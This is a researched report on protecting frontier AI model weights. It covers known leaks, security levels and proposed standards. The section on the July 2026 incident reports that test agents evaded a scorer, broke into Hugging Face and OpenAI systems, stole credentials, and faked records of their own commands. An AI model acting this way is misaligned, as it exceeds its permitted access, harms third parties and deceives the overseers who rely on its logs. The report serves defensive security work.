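Mistral lost control of a model in a similar way. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports. He described it as an old model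 that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". He didn't demand its removal, but suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

In both leaks, the developer had already sent the files to people outside the company, so no one needed to break into its systems. Security then depended on the least careful recipient. The Mistral copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file's origin, but this didn't stop anyone from downloading or running it. In 2024, RAND wrote that one of the two leaks was definitely the irreversible loss of a leading model, and that the other arguably was.

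The Mistral leak also supports a technical point in RAND's report, that a thief doesn't need the full file. The leaked version was quantised, which means that it stored each weight with fewer digits to save space. Even so, it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. The file name suggests 70 billion weights. If the file used four bits for each, it took up

$$70 \times 10^9 \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 35\ \text{gigabytes}$$

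compared with 140 gigabytes at the more usual 16 bits. A developer that sets its egress limit by the size of the full file would therefore have overestimated the delay by a factor of four.

These leaks are poor evidence about how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google protect their best models today, because those companies don't send the weights to outside researchers or ordinary customers. The closest equivalent is a cloud company that runs a model on the developer's behalf. Its staff aren't supposed to be able to read the weights, whereas Meta gave outside researchers, and Mistral gave a customer, files they could copy. Today's best models are also much larger. Llama's biggest version had 65 billion weights, about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a portable drive.

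### The missing record of thefts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. The Llama and Mistral leaks don't contradict this finding if "theft" means breaking in to take the weights, since the leaked copies came from people who had received them legitimately. As of early December 2026, no theft of weights from a frontier developer appears to have been confirmed.

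This is some evidence that developers' security works, but not much. The public learns of a theft only if someone notices and discloses it, and either can take a long time. Google took about 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's earliest copying, and OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year. The law doesn't ensure that the public finds out. Under European rules, reports of stolen weights go to officials rather than the public, and California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

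Suppose that a theft has a chance $v$ of becoming public within a few years. If $k$ thefts have taken place, and each one stays secret or comes out independently of the others, the chance that the public has heard of none is

$$(1-v)^k$$

If developers notice half of all thefts and half of those become public, $v$ is 25 percent, and the probability that four thefts would all stay secret is about 32 percent. According to RAND's government experts, the vast majority of top-tier state operations never become public, so $v$ might be 5 percent for these operations. The probability that four thefts would all stay secret is then about 81 percent. The current record is therefore roughly what one would expect whether such states have stolen no models or several.

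The two known leaks became public because the people behind them wanted to share the models. A state that stole a model to speed up its own research would want to keep the theft secret. It could run the copy in its own data centres, and outsiders might attribute any sudden progress to good research. Criminals could also use a stolen model quietly, but selling it or demanding a ransom would mean telling somebody. The lack of any known sale or ransom demand is therefore moderate evidence that criminals haven't obtained a frontier model, but almost no evidence about states.

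Even if nobody has stolen a model, this may be because few capable attackers have seriously tried, not because defences are strong. A thief needs a lot of expensive hardware to run a model of several terabytes. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best freely downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so many potential thieves could wait for a comparable model to be released. Waiting would be less attractive if a model could automate AI research, because a few months' lead would then be worth much more.

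A developer's own government may also know of a theft that the developer has not detected. Bengio and colleagues note that governments have access to classified intelligence on threats that AI companies lack. An intelligence service that discovered a stolen model abroad might have good reason to keep quiet, since a public accusation could reveal how it found out.

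## AI agents as intruders and as attackers' tools

The intruders described so far were people, though AI agents sometimes did part of the work, as in Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems and then took over part of OpenAI's own research systems, although nobody had told them to do either.

### Why the plans count the developer's own models

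An AI agent working inside a developer doesn't fit any of RAND's classes of attacker, because it can combine an insider's access with hacking skills that RAND expects only from groups with much larger budgets. RAND's SL3 measures against insiders are designed for people such as disgruntled researchers, who usually can't find unknown flaws in the software around the weights.

Other measures, such as background checks and armed guards, do nothing against an agent, which also can't carry a disk out of a data centre. A developer has to rely on confining the agent's software and monitoring what it does. Hobbhahn, and Clymer and colleagues, included models among those who might steal weights because a copy that got out would no longer be confined or monitored.

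Outside evaluators have started to assess this danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of "rogue deployment", in which agents run outside their developer's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

### How the July incidents unfolded

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

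The agents shared one service for installing software, and they used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on the shared service and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both late in the month |
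| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, fixed some flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about the break-in |
| 16–17 July | | Read Hugging Face's disclosure and asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
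| 19–20 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert and traced both intrusions to its own agents |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The people who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent use it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The failure was as much in sharing information as in technology. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes a response team on call day and night, but the team can still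 make the wrong decision if it hasn't been told what to look for.

### Numbers and motive

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

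The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they had read the test's published paper and inferred that an automated scorer would reject answers they hadn't reached legitimately. Hundreds of them then looked for ways to deceive the scorer, which led to the intrusion. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the agents gained nothing.

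OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises attempts to look up solutions online more, but it also describes agents that kept attacking after they had the answers. OpenAI found two further causes. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI had also rewarded similar behaviour during training without noticing, for example when an agent broke into a hidden program, copied it and got full credit for recreating it.

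The agents were trying to score well on a test, and stolen passwords looked useful for that. This is enough to explain the break-in, without any wish to escape or harm anyone. A developer therefore can't rely on its models having no reason to take weights, because access to the machines that hold them might one day look useful for an ordinary task.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. The cases were small and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are consistent only if the monitors use records other than these transcripts. A monitoring system that reads an agent's own transcript is less reliable than one that records the agent's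 actions from outside.

### Were OpenAI's weights within reach?

The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was more relevant to weight security. On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Agents gained full administrator access to a cluster that supported the sandboxes. Axios reported that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with that monitoring.

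No theft of OpenAI's weights has come to light. The cluster probably didn't hold any weights, because a sandbox only carries out the actions a model chooses, while the model itself runs on other machines. But the secrets included access tokens for the service that controls permissions in OpenAI's cloud. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine whether those tokens would have given access to the weights, because OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside the scope of their investigation. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

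By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the internal model's family and locked down the weights. It later moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps may have been simple caution, as the company also wanted to stop anyone from running a model that had just attacked two companies. Still, copies had been available in ordinary research locations until OpenAI removed them.

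On 29 July, six days after the first shutdown, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family still running with little traffic. The delay in finding a running copy of a dangerous model shows that the company didn't have a complete, current list of its copies. Without such a list, it is hard to reduce the number of places where copies exist, which was among the first steps RAND recommended to developers.

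The time OpenAI took to respond matters as well. The agents had a route to the internet from 8 July, and OpenAI cut off outbound traffic from their sandboxes on 20 July. If they had reached a two-terabyte model and copied it at the illustrative limit of 1 megabyte per second throughout, they would have moved

$$12 \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds} \times 10^6\ \text{bytes per second} \approx 1.04 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

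or about half of it. A transfer that large would probably have attracted more attention than anything the agents did. One of the larger files they took was 731 megabytes, and the model would be about 2,700 times that size.

An agent can also unintentionally expose weights to other thieves. During the July incidents, agents left stolen credentials and data in public places for other agents to fetch, and opened connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. Anyone watching could have used the credentials, data or connections.

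OpenAI's products had better protection against this behaviour than its research systems. In tests after the incident, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But research systems hold a developer's newest and most valuable weights, often months before customers can use the model.

### Doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

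In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios.

Anthropic's August risk report lists weight security, sandboxes and reviews of code changes among the measures meant to block a misbehaving model. Further monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour after the fact. In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that examples Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led them to think this monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

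The review was fairly lightweight, relying only on the internal report and not on any tests of the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but let the criticism stand, which makes the criticism more credible. Outsiders should probably expect Anthropic to take longer to notice a model copying its own weights than they had previously assumed, though the review gives them little basis for saying how much longer.

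### What cheap software flaws do to the scale

Outsiders can also use such agents to attack a developer. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones with downloadable weights, to reach comparable abilities soon. It advises all organisations to treat attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat.

RAND's classes of attacker assume that money buys a certain amount of skill. At $500,000 for a Chrome flaw, RAND's example price, an OC3 budget of $1 million buys two such flaws and an OC4 budget of $10 million buys 20. If AI lowered the price to $50,000, the OC3 group could afford

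$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{\$50{,}000} = 20$$

as many as the state operation could buy before. A criminal group with 20 unknown flaws is a threat that SL3's two independent layers of defence weren't designed for.

Each security level is defined by the attackers it stops, but the lists of measures for the levels date from 2024. If crime syndicates become more capable, a system with every measure on the SL3 list could fall below SL3 even though the system hasn't changed. Similarly, a developer that finishes the SL4 list in 2028 may get less protection than RAND intended.

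Easier access to software flaws doesn't, however, help a crime syndicate get a spy hired at the company or enlist a government's help to intercept communications. A syndicate with AI tools would resemble an OC4 attacker in hacking but remain OC3 in most other respects. Defences that don't depend on flawless software, such as SL4's hardware limits on bandwidth, should also lose less of their value.

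The July attack may have been too expensive for a criminal group. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products allow, and it launched tens of thousands of them. Its report doesn't include the cost, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in AI model credits, or 40 percent of an OC3 budget, just to study the attack. However, the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly, so this obstacle may not last.

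### Defenders have the same tools

AI is already finding software flaws in large numbers. By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

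Much of this is good news, because flaws usually enter the databases when somebody reports them so that the maker can fix them. The share of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has also stayed near 1.4 percent, so attackers haven't been able to use a growing fraction of what AI finds.

Although the share of flaws that were exploited stayed constant, the total doubled, so on these figures the number exploited rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. The figures also leave out flaws that an attacker finds and keeps secret, which are the ones a state would save for stealing a developer's weights.

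Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4 percent were therefore marked as fixed, although many of the reports may be recent. Until the maintainers fix a flaw, developers that use the software have to protect themselves in some other way.

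A simple model makes it easier to see when the two effects cancel out. Suppose that a system has $n$ serious flaws, that the defender fixes each one in time with probability $d$, and that an attacker finds each one with probability $a$. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one flaw to use is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - a(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If a system has 100 flaws, the defender fixes 90 percent of them and the attacker finds 10 percent, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw. If AI triples the attacker's share to 30 percent and the defender doesn't improve, that chance rises to 95 percent. If the defender also uses AI and fixes 97 percent, the chance is 60 percent, slightly lower than at the start. These numbers are invented, but a developer that keeps testing and repairing its systems can plausibly stop its risk from rising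 as attackers adopt AI, while one that leaves its defences unchanged becomes more vulnerable.

Frontier developers have an advantage over most other companies because they can use their best models on their own systems before anyone else has them. Since the incident, OpenAI has used its models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws, and it recommends that companies continually attack their own systems with AI agents. Hobbhahn suggests giving security teams new models three months early, which would make the most of this advantage as long as the teams can fix the flaws the models find.

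Defenders can't always use the best tools. During the July attack, Hugging Face's security team wanted frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because it contained attack code, The Record reported. The team switched to a model with downloadable weights that it ran itself. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as one improvement that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

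## What reaching SL4 and SL5 would take

SL4 and SL5 depend on buildings, chips and vetting programmes that take years to set up. In the July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues estimate that a developer needs about one year to reach SL3, two to three years for SL4, and at least five years for SL5. They think companies can reach SL4 with private investment, but that SL5 also requires active support from national security agencies. Counting from July 2026, a developer would reach SL4 between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and SL5 in mid-2031 at the earliest. These estimates are rough, and the paper gives no calculation for them.

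### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed account of the top level is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the SL5 Task Force's preliminary draft of March 2026. Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote it with help from about 100 technical specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The people thanked in it include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's Jason Clinton and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but this doesn't mean that they endorse the text or that their employers have committed to it.

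This first version is meant mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. The goal is for such a company to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. This version therefore covers only what a company has to start years ahead. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use.

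### Isolating the weights

Under the standard, a developer does all its work with protected models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network are Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the few programs that must read them, for example to train or run the model. State hackers with a stock of unknown software flaws can't exploit them over the internet because the machines aren't connected to it. They would first need a person, a device or a poisoned file on the inside.

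The rules for code get stricter closer to the weights. An enclave runs only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents can try untested code only outside the enclaves, on the wider network, where experiments designed by AI models run in confined environments. The draft has no measures aimed specifically at a model that tries to escape, but it says the defences against states should cover much of that danger.

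The last barrier is a hardware cap on the data that leaves an enclave, which should hold even if an attacker controls every program inside. The task force hasn't set a rate. RAND's 2024 benchmark allowed 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated SL5 network. If a developer applied that figure to an enclave with a two-terabyte model, a thief would need 40 months to copy the file, or four months after shrinking it to a tenth of its size. The same cap also limits what the model can do for its owner. At about four bytes of text per token, it allows

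$$\frac{50 \times 10^9\ \text{bytes}}{30 \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds} \times 4\ \text{bytes per token}} \approx 4{,}800\ \text{tokens per second}$$

which is enough for roughly 100 agents that each write 50 tokens a second without a break. A company with thousands of research agents would hit the cap quickly. The task force suggests deleting the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans that weaker models then carry out. Compressing the text would help too. But a tight cap and a large automated research staff clearly pull against each other, and nobody has published a design that shows how well the two fit together.

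Training across several sites may be harder still. Each enclave must fit inside one facility and can't be networked to another, so large transfers travel on encrypted drives. The task force speculates that sites could exchange training updates once a day this way, but says distributed training might be infeasible. Other traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. The task force isn't sure that even two devices would stop a state.

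### Buildings, chips, people and suppliers

The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. These rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Visitors enter through pairs of interlocking doors that keep anyone from slipping in behind them. Shielded racks around the machines that hold the weights must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because states can reconstruct data from the signals that electronics give off. An advanced model might also vary those signals to send messages out. Such shielding is hard to add to a finished data centre, so companies have to plan for it before construction.

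Chips take even longer. A processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an attacker who controls the host computer can try to read them then. The task force wants AI chips that deny the host access to the weights, encrypt everything they send to each other, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial security designs generally aren't built to withstand physical attacks. Another unsolved problem is that an attacker might combine several permitted operations into one that leaks the weights, like the harmless-looking function in RAND's SL3 example that returns one weight at a time. Chip makers need to know the requirements before they finish a design, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 will find no suitable chips for sale.

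The standard sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, and those closest to the weights are also interviewed, as are their references. Only people at the top level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. These measures should make it harder to plant an agent in the company, a method that scored high in RAND's table of attacks. But a company can use only the sources that the law opens to private employers, and a state can prepare an agent for those checks. The standard lists as an open question whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. It also leaves open whether privacy law in California and Illinois permits the monitoring it proposes, and how much assurance it gives when a company's own security chief certifies its buildings.

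The rules for suppliers cover hardware and data. Developers must inspect components for tampering, with X-rays if necessary, and buy from several manufacturers where they can. They must also keep outside training data in a separate area until it passes screening, because a state could poison it to sabotage the model or make it leak secrets. According to the standard, the best available detection of poisoned data is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so this part of SL5 needs a research breakthrough as well as time and money.

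### Sealed hardware for the weights

An isolated network can't serve customers, so RAND proposed in 2024 that developers keep weights for commercial use in sealed devices. Gekker and colleagues describe such a device in more detail and call it a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure.

A module designed to protect the weights would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only a few fixed functions. That would leave less to attack, and engineers might even be able to prove mathematically that the design is secure. Confidential computing, the closest technology on the market, depends on dozens of other components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights.

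Several pieces are still missing:

- **A suitable chip.** Today's sealed modules contain fairly simple cryptographic hardware. This one needs the power of a full AI chip, ideally with a performance loss below 10 percent.
- **Tamper resistance against states.** Existing certification standards weren't written with such attackers in mind. Leading firms estimate that development would take 18 months to four years.
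- **Answers that don't give the model away.** An attacker can train a copy on a model's answers without ever touching its weights. Cryptographers spent decades proving which operations a sealed module can safely offer, and there is no comparable theory for AI models.
- **Rules for the keys.** Somebody has to hold the keys that load and unlock the weights, and whoever does becomes a target.

Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production. It would also be designed mainly to run models rather than train them. A developer that automates research keeps training new models, so it would still need something like the enclaves to protect its most valuable weights.

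### Nevo's plan for a national sprint

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argued a year later that companies wouldn't build all this without the government. They bear only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden backdoor, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, therefore proposed a programme that the White House would coordinate over two to three years. Its largest part concerns data centres and has three steps:

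1. Government agencies study what an SL5 data centre would require, and whether they could convert an existing site.
2. The Defense or Energy Department backs small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could also shelter a finished model that turned out to need protection.
3. The government builds full-scale facilities with private partners, at a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars. It would own them and run them much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

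Meanwhile, the military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and other agencies would release anti-tamper technology they have so far withheld. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them, using previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception. Commercial testers can't fully imitate a state's attacks, so this might be the only realistic test of whether an SL5 system works.

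Nevo's estimate of two to three years looks optimistic next to the five-year minimum in *AI Security Priorities*, of which Nevo is a senior author. The two figures are compatible if the sprint produces tools and pilot sites and the large data centres follow later, but Nevo gives no completion date for the data centres. The proposal also doesn't discuss the risk that a single government could misuse the most capable models if they were kept in buildings it owns.

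The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it seems because their authors overlap. Nevo worked on both RAND reports, the sprint proposal and the research agenda. Three of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations, as the agenda discloses.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

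Even if all these measures worked perfectly, a developer could still lose the methods behind its models. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND listed 44 ways to steal such algorithmic insights. They took 38 from the 2024 list of ways to steal weights and added six, including getting employees to reveal information in conversation, exploiting what former employees know, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

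Unlike a weight file, an insight can exist in code, a design document, a chat and many people's heads at once. It can also be short enough to leak in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

An egress limit is useless against something that small. At RAND's example limit of 1 percent a year, or about 630 bytes per second for a two-terabyte model, the weights would take a century to copy, while a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take

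$$\frac{10{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{630\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 16\ \text{seconds}$$

RAND proposes compartmentalisation, which means splitting up the knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) cover the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and each assumes the weights already have the corresponding protection.

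| Level | Main additions for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection on important devices; private test versions of models | Very small |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
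| ISL4 | Cryptographic separation of compartments; soundproof, shielded rooms; rules on travel and social media | Changes how the company operates |
| ISL5 | No one works in two top compartments; no remote work; government-style clearance; housing on site | Security comes before keeping systems running |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks thieves mostly want the weights. But a foreign intelligence service could then recruit a researcher who has never had access to a weight file. The researcher knows how the team trains its models and can read its design documents. Separate storage, hardware limits and the vetting of people near the weights wouldn't stop the researcher from passing on the important parts of the method. ISL2 keeps the method from other teams, but isn't meant to stop an insider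 who legitimately knows it.

The foreign service gets no working model this way and needs chips, data and engineers to use what it has learned. A large state may well have them. RAND cites research showing that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year, that is a factor of

$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

so a state whose methods are a year behind could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. It could use the methods for later models too, whereas stolen weights go out of date. Some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently, so a company doesn't have to guard all of them this closely.

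### The cost in research speed

Security at these levels slows research, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much. RAND's workshop participants mostly agreed that strict measures work and are expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection is worth the expense. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were necessary or cost-effective.

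A rough calculation helps to see what the answer depends on. Take a developer with a six-month lead over a foreign rival, and assume that isolation costs it 20 percent of its research speed. In a year it makes 9.6 months of progress instead of 12, so it gives up 2.4 months of its lead. A theft would cost it all six. If isolation reliably prevents theft and only the lead matters, it pays off once the chance of a theft within the year exceeds

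$$\frac{2.4}{6} = 40\%$$

For a three-month lead, the figure is 80 percent. That is high, although a state's top-priority operation against a weakly protected developer might well reach it. The calculation also leaves out the harm a thief could do with a model that has no safeguards, which is the main reason Hobbhahn and others want the protection.

The developer falls the same 2.4 months behind its domestic competitors, with no offsetting advantage over them if they weren't going to steal from it. This makes Nevo's argument about competition fairly convincing. A rule that bound every American developer would remove that disadvantage, though it would still slow all of them relative to foreign rivals.

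Automated research might change the drawbacks of SL4 and SL5. Windowless rooms and travel bans don't burden AI agents, and a company that earns more from its models' research than from customers gives up less by keeping the models offline. But the agents would still need to move data in and out of the enclaves, so the burden would shift from staff working conditions to the bandwidth cap.

The claim that companies can't do this alone is strongest for a few things. Only a government can check an applicant against its classified intelligence or test a company's defenses with a state's real attack methods. Only agencies and their contractors can use the best encryption devices and the government's trusted chip factories. Gekker and colleagues also say that private companies can't build isolated facilities independently. That seems overstated, since the SL5 standard describes how a private company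 could build one. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies can reach SL4 without any government help, so a company can't excuse failing to reach it by saying that it needs the government.

### Help from the US government

The main US law so far is the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, enacted on 18 December 2025. Section 6601 orders the director of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by states, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The agency must also identify vulnerabilities and work with outside organisations. A bipartisan Senate bill similarly called for an NSA "playbook" on dangers such as insiders and the theft of weights, as SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* reported. The NSA's guidance could give developers knowledge about state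 attackers that they can't get elsewhere, but section 6601 mainly places duties on the government, and developers can ignore the advice.

Section 1513 could have more force because it requires the Defense Department to develop a framework for the digital and physical security of the AI it acquires, and then to write this into its contracting rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the rules would bind contractors that develop, store or host AI for the department. However, they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The department must also weigh the costs of its requirements against the benefits, so it is far from certain to require SL5.

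Neither section sets up government vetting for developers' staff. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed such vetting among projects worth starting, along with better ways to share classified warnings. They suggest either extending security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or running selected checks, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence services, without a formal clearance. Companies can already obtain some clearances through classified contracts. Extending them further may require new legal authority, and strict vetting could deter some of the researchers developers most want to hire. The SL5 Task Force hasn't yet worked out how to screen people who aren't US citizens.

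## Outside estimates of the level developers have reached

No frontier developer appears to have publicly claimed a RAND security level for its weights. Google DeepMind names levels only as recommendations, and xAI names no level but claims to stop every motivated attacker short of a state. The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, comes closest to a self-assessment. It called ordinary industry controls the "status quo" and placed roughly SL3 one step above them, which suggests that Google's baseline at the time was below SL3. Anthropic has said only that neither it nor any other developer can defend against states.

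Companies have some reason not to disclose the security level they have reached. Attackers would learn from a precise claim how much effort to plan for, and a false claim in a safety framework could lead to a fine in California. The available estimates therefore come from people who have worked at these companies, talk to their security staff or reason from public facts.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

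The earliest estimate is from Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, when it consisted of two part-time people. In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish gave an "informed guess" that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, probably with large differences between companies. Ladish was an outsider by then, and relied on RAND's interim report because the full one had not yet been published. Ladish thought commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

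In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimated that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 as of December 2024 and that Google might be at SL3. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading startups could interact with the weights in their daily research, and concluded that the risk from insiders kept these companies from reaching a level above SL2. Dean based several of the forecasts partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, and warned that many of the forecasts were highly uncertain. In one poll, respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

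In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might be starting on SL4 and some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force and so deals with these companies directly, but the estimate was her own, and she said that nobody states the levels publicly. She also said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's benchmark forbids that from SL2 upwards, so a company where it was true had not finished SL2.

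*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions to govern AI, states that no company met SL3 in July 2025.

The most favourable estimate is also the most recent. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Bearman (2026) wrote in May that frontier AI companies' security was "broadly equivalent" to SL3, but he didn't explain how he reached that view. The article appeared in *The Attack Surface*, a newsletter from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Bearman works, but posts there are individual views.

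The same article criticises Anthropic for "a low baseline security posture". In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. The unauthorised use of Mythos followed in April. The low baseline seems slightly at odds with Anthropic's inclusion in a group at SL3, but both judgements can be right because none of these lapses exposed weights.

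RAND's own researchers give only indirect evidence. In their July 2026 research agenda, Gekker, Nevo and others allow about a year for reaching SL3. If they were counting from developers' security at the time, they thought a typical developer was still below SL3, two months after Bearman put the industry at that level. But they may have had in mind a company starting with little security in place.

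The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes current best practice as short of SL5, the highest level. It also describes AI research as likely, on the default path, to reach the automation thresholds before developers reach SL5.

### How far the estimates really disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the estimates' different dates. Dean described security in December 2024, before Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 controls, and predicted that American developers would reach SL3 during 2026 by restricting the connections out of their data centres. Bearman's estimate from May 2026 roughly matches that forecast. Thiergart's view from May 2025 is also compatible with the claim, two months later, that nobody met SL3, since a company just finishing SL2 doesn't meet SL3 yet.

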